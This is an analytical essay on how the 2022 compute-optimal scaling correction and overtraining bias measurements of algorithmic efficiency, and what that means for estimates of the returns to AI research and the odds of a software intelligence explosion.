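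Overtraining can hide real progress or exaggerate it. Suppose that over two years better methods make training nine times as efficient, by letting a developer reach the same loss with a third of the parameters and a third of the text. In those two years, the developer also moves from the compute-optimal split to one as overtrained as Llama 3 8B's. For the same loss, the costs compare like this:

| Model | Reduction in training compute | Reduction in inference compute per token |
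|---|---|---|
| Old methods, compute-optimal | 1 | 1 |
| New methods, compute-optimal | 9 | 3 |
| New methods, overtrained | 1.6 | 12.7 |

A researcher who knows only the training compute would measure a gain of 1.6 and conclude that methods had barely improved. One who knows only the inference compute would measure a gain of 12.7, more than four times the gain from the new methods alone. This bias appears only when the degree of overtraining changes. If the developer had overtrained by the same amount at the start, the researchers would measure the true gains of 9 for training compute and 3 for inference compute.

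The degree of overtraining has risen a great deal since 2022. Patel and Han say that frontier models now have up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which is close to Llama 3 8B's. Epoch AI's estimate for recent open-weight models is about 20 times. By the corrected formula, a dense model at 20 times the ratio takes about 2.2 times as much training compute as a compute-optimal model of equal loss and has about a third of the parameters. If developers made this shift evenly over four years, a true threefold annual gain in training efficiency would look like a gain of about 2.5-fold. The annual reduction in inference compute would look about a third larger than better methods alone could explain. The formula predicted the results of very long training runs poorly in Sardana and colleagues' experiments, so the real bias in measured training efficiency may be larger.

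A similar effect may have influenced the results of Mertens and colleagues. They estimated that shared progress reached 7.8-fold by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and was 7.5-fold in the last period. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that progress stopped. More overtraining could produce this pattern by raising compute faster than scores. So could a change in the mix of models, since many of the entries are variants of the same base models.

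Mertens and colleagues also presume that greater efficiency is one cause of falling inference prices, though they did not measure the connection. Part of any such fall could come from overtraining, because developers who use more compute for training can serve a smaller model. If parameter and token counts were published, researchers could remove this effect by replacing each overtrained model with the compute-optimal model of equal predicted loss before comparing years. Developers of the largest proprietary models rarely publish those counts, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for these models.

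## What counting the correction does to estimates of the returns to research

The returns parameter r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The 2022 correction can change the growth rate of efficiency but hardly affects that of effort, because the experiments behind it were a tiny part of all AI research. Even a modest change in r could matter, since most published estimates are close to 1, the value above which automated research would keep speeding itself up.

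The growth rates below are in log points a year. A quantity that doubles every year grows by ln 2, or 0.69 log points, and one that triples grows by ln 3, or 1.10.

### Published estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research effort by the number of papers published on a subject each year. They estimated an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, not yearly data, so they had to assume that progress occurred at a constant rate.

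Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. The transformer, for example, connects its layers in a way inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after November 2022. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and compute by 1.3. They weighted the two by their estimated shares of research spending, about one third and two thirds, which gives 1.15 for total research effort. With efficiency growing by about 1.1, r comes to 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers.

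This second measure leaves out research done outside OpenAI, which affects the estimate of r only if that research grew at a different rate from OpenAI's. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly, in which case the true r is higher.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies (0.86) and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency here mainly means the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, not to train it.

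Tadepalli also calculates the return on the other kind of progress that the model requires, a growing range of tasks that AI can do:

(k × s × growth rate of the time horizon)/((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The time horizon is the length of task that AI systems complete successfully half the time. It grows by 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software (s = 0.46). The constant k = 1.31 converts longer horizons into automated work, so each doubling automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. The constant σ = 0.61 describes how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. The result is 3.45, well above 1. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs in a simulation, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them.

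Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly 1 from a rough calibration in which efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Their measure of effort combines staff with compute for experiments. They would also include the compute companies use to run AI on research work, but its share of spending is unknown. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this compute would make measured effort grow faster, so r would fall unless progress had also sped up.

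Cunningham and colleagues argue that an r above 1 isn't enough for acceleration. They multiply r by how much a more capable AI adds to research effort and by how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With r at 1, acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise research effort by 15%. Engineers at Anthropic have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% a point and is probably an overestimate. At 9%, acceleration would require an r of about 1.7.

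Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, including one from Davidson and Houlden and one that Erdil and colleagues made for chess programs:

| Source | Basis | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
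| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, staff and experiments | 1 | none |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Six of the seven estimates are within 0.3 of 1, and only one of the ranges excludes it.

### Why the growth rate of efficiency matters most

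In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs exactly. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Efficiency growth matters so much because its measurements disagree. Tadepalli averages four of them, giving half the weight to the first in this table and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows what r would be if each were the only source:

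| What the measurement covers | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open models at a fixed score on science questions, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models (Ho and colleagues) | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.10 |

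The 2022 correction is almost absent from all four measurements. The price data begin in April 2024, two years after Hoffmann and colleagues published the new rule. Ho and colleagues' trend mostly leaves the correction out because their formula has separate terms for parameters and text. The third measurement is from another field, and the fourth excludes gains that depend on scale. There is therefore no reason to subtract the correction from the 1.07.

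A gain of that size would matter if it were included, because r drops to 1 if efficiency growth falls by just 6%, from 0.92 to 0.86. Gundlach and colleagues put the correction at 3.7-fold, which is 0.12 log points a year when spread over 11 years. Subtracting that from Tadepalli's growth rate would lower r to 0.93 and the share of draws with r above 1 from 56% to roughly 43%.

The 45% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. In the simulation, growth in research effort varies only between 0.64 and 1.15. But Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing by 0.21 would give an r of 4.4, so the choice of which staff to count can matter as much as the rate of progress.

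### A worked illustration

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Suppose research effort grew by 0.86 log points a year throughout those 11 years. Then

r = ln 3,360/(11 × 0.86) = 8.12/9.46 = 0.86

(It is a coincidence that r equals the growth rate of effort.) Leaving out some of the gains lowers r:

| Gains counted | Total gain | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | r |
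|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,360 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| All except the 2022 correction | 908 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| All except the switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 9.5 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Neither of these two scale-dependent gains | 2.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These values don't estimate the real r, because the 0.86 for research effort describes company staff since late 2022, while the efficiency gains come mostly from earlier years. If effort grew half as fast in those earlier years, every value of r in the table would double. Only the differences between the values are informative. The correction adds 0.14 to r, and the transformer adds 0.62.

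Even the 0.14 is probably too high, because the corrected loss formula lowers the gain from 3.7-fold to 2.4-fold, or to between 1.6-fold and 2-fold for GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher as their developers trained them.

The length of the period matters more than the choice between these figures. A one-off gain adds ln(gain)/(years × 0.86) to r, so it adds almost four times as much over 3 years as over 11:

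| Size of the correction | Added to r over 11 years | Added to r over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 2-fold | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 2.4-fold | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3.7-fold | 0.14 | 0.51 |

An analyst who measures progress from 2020 to 2023 could therefore find an r above 1 mainly because developers fixed one mistake in that time.

The starting date also determines whether the loss from the 2020 rule counts. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the correction only cancels that loss, so the r of 0.72 excludes the correction but still includes the loss. Excluding both brings r back to 0.86. A record that starts in 2020 has the opposite problem, because it includes only the correction.

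Subtracting the correction from a growth rate that never included it is an error, and it can be large enough to change the conclusion. Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.99 log points a year gives an r of 1.15. They separately put the correction at up to fourfold. Spreading a fourfold gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and subtracting it from the trend would lower r to 0.97, which is below the threshold. An analyst who wants to include the correction should add it to the trend. A twofold gain over the same nine years would raise r to 1.24.

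### How the correction can inflate r

Cunningham and colleagues note that a ratio of two growth rates equals r only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. A single large correction in a short record breaks that condition.

Developers are already close to the best split between model size and training text, so changing the split can't provide a second 3.7-fold gain. Yet treating the first gain as part of a steady trend over three years implies that similar research should produce another 3.7-fold gain in the next three years.

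Cunningham and colleagues discuss this problem more generally. Some parts of AI training have limited room to improve. If the low-level programs that run on a chip reach 50% of its possible speed, improving them can at most double the speed. AI could help researchers use up such gains quickly, so progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down again. The same can happen when AI helps with only one of two necessary processes. If the two use equal amounts of compute, improving one can at most double overall efficiency, even if that process eventually needs no compute. Cunningham and colleagues also think that filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time boost.

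The other cause of inflation is growing compute. Researchers usually calculate efficiency as whatever improvement compute does not explain. In the simplest version, with P for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and C for training compute,

P = A × C

so A is P/C. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

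P = min(A, C) × C

If the algorithms are already good enough for much larger training runs, A is greater than C, and P equals C². An analyst who still uses the first formula will calculate A as P/C, which equals C, so measured efficiency will grow exactly as fast as compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year and research effort growing by 0.86 log points, the analyst would report an r of 1.6 even if research had not improved the algorithms at all.

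The 2022 correction can produce a milder version of this error. Growing compute alone produces an apparent gain of about 56% a year over the 2020 rule, and counting that gain would add 0.52 to r, whereas using the new rule as the baseline would add nothing.

The whole record of algorithmic progress might depend on scale in this way. Forethought's doubling time is about 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute. If research effort grew by 0.86 log points a year, the first gives an r of 1.4 and the second an r of 0.7. Both estimates rest on figures that are now out of date. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer than 13 months.

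Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for such methods. They would have had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers or automated systems could start looking for those algorithms, as academic groups with little compute already do to some extent. The historical record at fixed compute would then underestimate what research could achieve. This is plausible, but no one has measured r for a field that has made this change.

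### How leaving it out can deflate r

Removing the correction from the record while still counting all the research effort biases the estimated returns to research downward. Most research projects fail or bring small improvements, a few bring large ones, and researchers have to try many projects to find those few. An estimate that leaves out the largest successes still includes the effort spent on the failed projects that led to them.

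The r of 0.10 in the illustration is the clearest case, because it leaves out both the transformer and the correction, while the growth rate of effort still includes the people who looked for better networks and better ways to scale them. Removing only the successful teams' effort would not fix this mismatch. Hoffmann and colleagues' work was too small a part of the total to change the growth rate much, and nobody knew beforehand which teams would succeed.

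How to treat the correction therefore depends partly on whether similar gains will keep coming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of small refinements and rare large changes. If so, it is normal for a decade to include two large gains and many years without one. Leaving out the two that occurred would understate average progress, just as leaving out years with earthquakes would understate an insurer's average costs. The correction would then count as an ordinary draw from a very uneven distribution, even though developers can't repeat it.

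But two events are little evidence of how often such gains occur. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate, observing two in 11 years is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 every 11 years. If the average gain were as large as the average of the two in the illustration, r could be between 0.2 and 2.8. This calculation is crude, because the transformer's gain was much larger than the correction's, and the mismatch between periods remains. Still, the small number of large gains alone produces a range about as wide as Tadepalli's.

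The correction also may not belong in the same group as the transformer, because its size depended on an earlier mistake, whereas the transformer improved on methods that researchers had refined for years. Later recipe corrections, such as those for scarce text, suggest that new mistakes appear, but the evidence for their size comes mostly from small models.

For estimates that cover a long period, the case for including the correction is stronger, because leaving it out changes r by only about 0.05 to 0.14 and requires a judgment about which discoveries count. For estimates that cover three years, the risk of mistaking a one-off fix for a trend is more serious.

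Overtraining can also make r look too low when researchers measure progress by training compute. In the earlier example, a four-year move to 20 times the Chinchilla ratio made a true threefold annual gain look like about 2.5-fold. With research effort growing by 0.86 log points a year, that would lower the measured r from 1.28 to 1.07.

The bias goes the other way for Tadepalli's main measurement, which tracks the cost of running models after allowing for better hardware. At the pace in the example, overtraining alone would reduce inference compute by about 0.27 log points a year. If the price data include a shift that large, removing it would lower Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 0.91. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. With hardware fixed, companies would have to divert that compute from other uses,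 so overtraining could not keep increasing the number of automated researchers for long.

### Faster progress and stronger dependence on compute

The correction is a small part of a larger disagreement about how fast efficiency is growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that it grows about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a current guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The figures differ partly because the higher one includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

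Epoch AI says that using the higher rate should raise estimates of r several-fold. If only the efficiency rate changes, the increase is about twofold, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from papers would rise from 1.89 to about 4.0, and their estimate from OpenAI's inputs from 0.96 to 2.0. If progress was slower before reinforcement learning became common, which Epoch AI considers possible, these values are too high because they combine a recent rate of progress with research effort from an earlier period.

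Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that the measured rate could also be wrong because companies choose how much text to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the most text also have the best algorithms, a statistical model will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to the text and underestimate progress. But a company with better algorithms may need less text than its rivals, which would lead the model to overestimate progress. It is hard to know which effect is larger. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of Ho and colleagues' estimate, which would put r far below 1.

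Epoch AI also argues that existing estimates of r are much too high, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. If a few old discoveries became more valuable as training runs grew, the models behind these estimates attribute to research some progress that came from growth in compute. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would stop. The author now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, and gives a roughly 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

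One reply is that automated researchers might find improvements that need no extra training compute, either many small ones or a few large ones that human researchers have overlooked. Epoch AI doubts this would be easy, since people have presumably been looking for them already. The 2022 correction weakens that objection. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text needed no new component and no more compute per model, yet developers of the largest models missed it for two years.

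Another reply is that gains from better data may depend less on scale than gains from better architectures do. If so, AI systems could keep improving by building better tasks for reinforcement learning, even with training compute fixed. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but notes that gains from data could depend on scale too.

Research also needs compute for experiments, which is a separate limit from the size of training runs. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed cuts the effective r to a third of its original value, if experiments account for two thirds of research input and companies can replace some of them with more thought. All their estimates then fall below 1. The estimate based on papers becomes 0.63, and the one based on OpenAI's inputs becomes 0.32.

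It isn't clear how well thought can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, staff and compute appeared to be good substitutes. But when they assumed that research requires experiments at the scale of the largest models, the two appeared to be strict complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other. In that case, fixed compute would prevent an intelligence explosion whatever the value of r.

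If some substitution is possible, the outcome depends on how the adjustments combine. If annual progress is tenfold and the estimates are cut to a third to account for fixed experiment compute, the estimate based on papers becomes 1.3 and the one based on OpenAI's inputs becomes 0.7. Both would be lower if they accounted for gains that came from larger training runs.
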